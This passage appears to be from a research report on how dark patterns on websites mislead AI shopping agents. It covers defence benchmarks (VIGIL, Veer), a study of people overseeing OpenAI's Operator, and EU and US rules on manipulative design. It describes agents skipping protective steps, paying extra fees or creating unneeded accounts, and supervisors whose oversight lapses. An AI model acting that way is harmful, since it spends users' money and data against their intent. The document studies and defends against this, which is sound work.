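| Explanation of dark patterns | 17.0% / 69.3% | 50.0% / 39.7% | 26.7% / 31.7% |
| VIGIL, which checks actions against the user's intent | 15.9% / 59.1% | 39.7% / 38.2% | 9.5% / 5.4% |
| Veer | 4.5% / 85.2% | 14.7% / 67.6% | 0.3% / 41.0% |

VIGIL prevented most of the deception in the shopping test but hardly ever let the agent finish safely, so a low rate of deception isn't enough to show that a defence works. When the researchers made Veer block actions instead of correcting the page, safe completion on pages with one dark pattern fell from 85.2% to 50%, below the rate with no protection. Veer addresses the cause that Tang and colleagues identified by adding the protective steps that an agent focused on its task leaves out.

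### Human oversight

Some agents ask the user before taking a sensitive action. To test human oversight, Tang and colleagues had their 22 participants do eight tasks alone and watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. Participants could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

The paper reports that oversight improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks compared with people working alone, but its figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Much of the improvement may be due to Operator itself. In an earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns, and the supervised agent avoided those same patterns 91% to 100% of the time. At the other five, Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation, so these are a better test of what a human supervisor adds.

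| Dark pattern | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected consent | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |

Each figure comes from roughly 11 people, so the decline for registration could be due to chance. But three quarters of the supervisors let the agent create an account that wasn't needed. A cautious agent that asks for confirmation passes the decision to a person, who may regard registration as normal and mistakenly approve it.

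Supervising an agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing a dark pattern in 34% of the tasks they supervised and 41% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. These participants may have been more willing to stop than real users, who would lose the purchase they wanted.

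Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In interviews and observations with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't realise their oversight had lapsed. Oversight therefore seems most useful when people review only a few consequential decisions and have enough information to judge them.

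### Rules for websites

A legal ban on manipulative designs, or dark patterns, can protect both people and software agents when it removes those designs from web pages. According to *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026), Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fraud law, the Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer laws already cover dark patterns in the United States.

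A shop that stops preselecting insurance protects both customers who would overlook the ticked box and agents that would see it but leave it ticked. Guo and colleagues recommend that regulators concentrate on designs that hide or obscure the truth, which were the hardest for both groups in their study. A rule that refusing must take no more steps than accepting should also help both, because extra steps put people off and agents skip them.

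Rules that require websites to disclose information are less likely to carry over to agents. A clear statement of an extra fee helps a person who reads it and objects, but an agent may read it and pay anyway. An "Advertisement" label above a button can be enough for a careful shopper but missing from the part of the page that an agent's software marks for the model. In that case, the agent's developer is in a better position than the website to fix the problem, because the website has already labelled the advertisement.

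Responsibility is harder to assign when the page is deceptive and the agent also fails to resist it. Guo and colleagues note that the fault might be the website designer's or the agent developer's. It is also less clear whether a ban written to protect users' decisions covers a design that misleads only the software acting for them.
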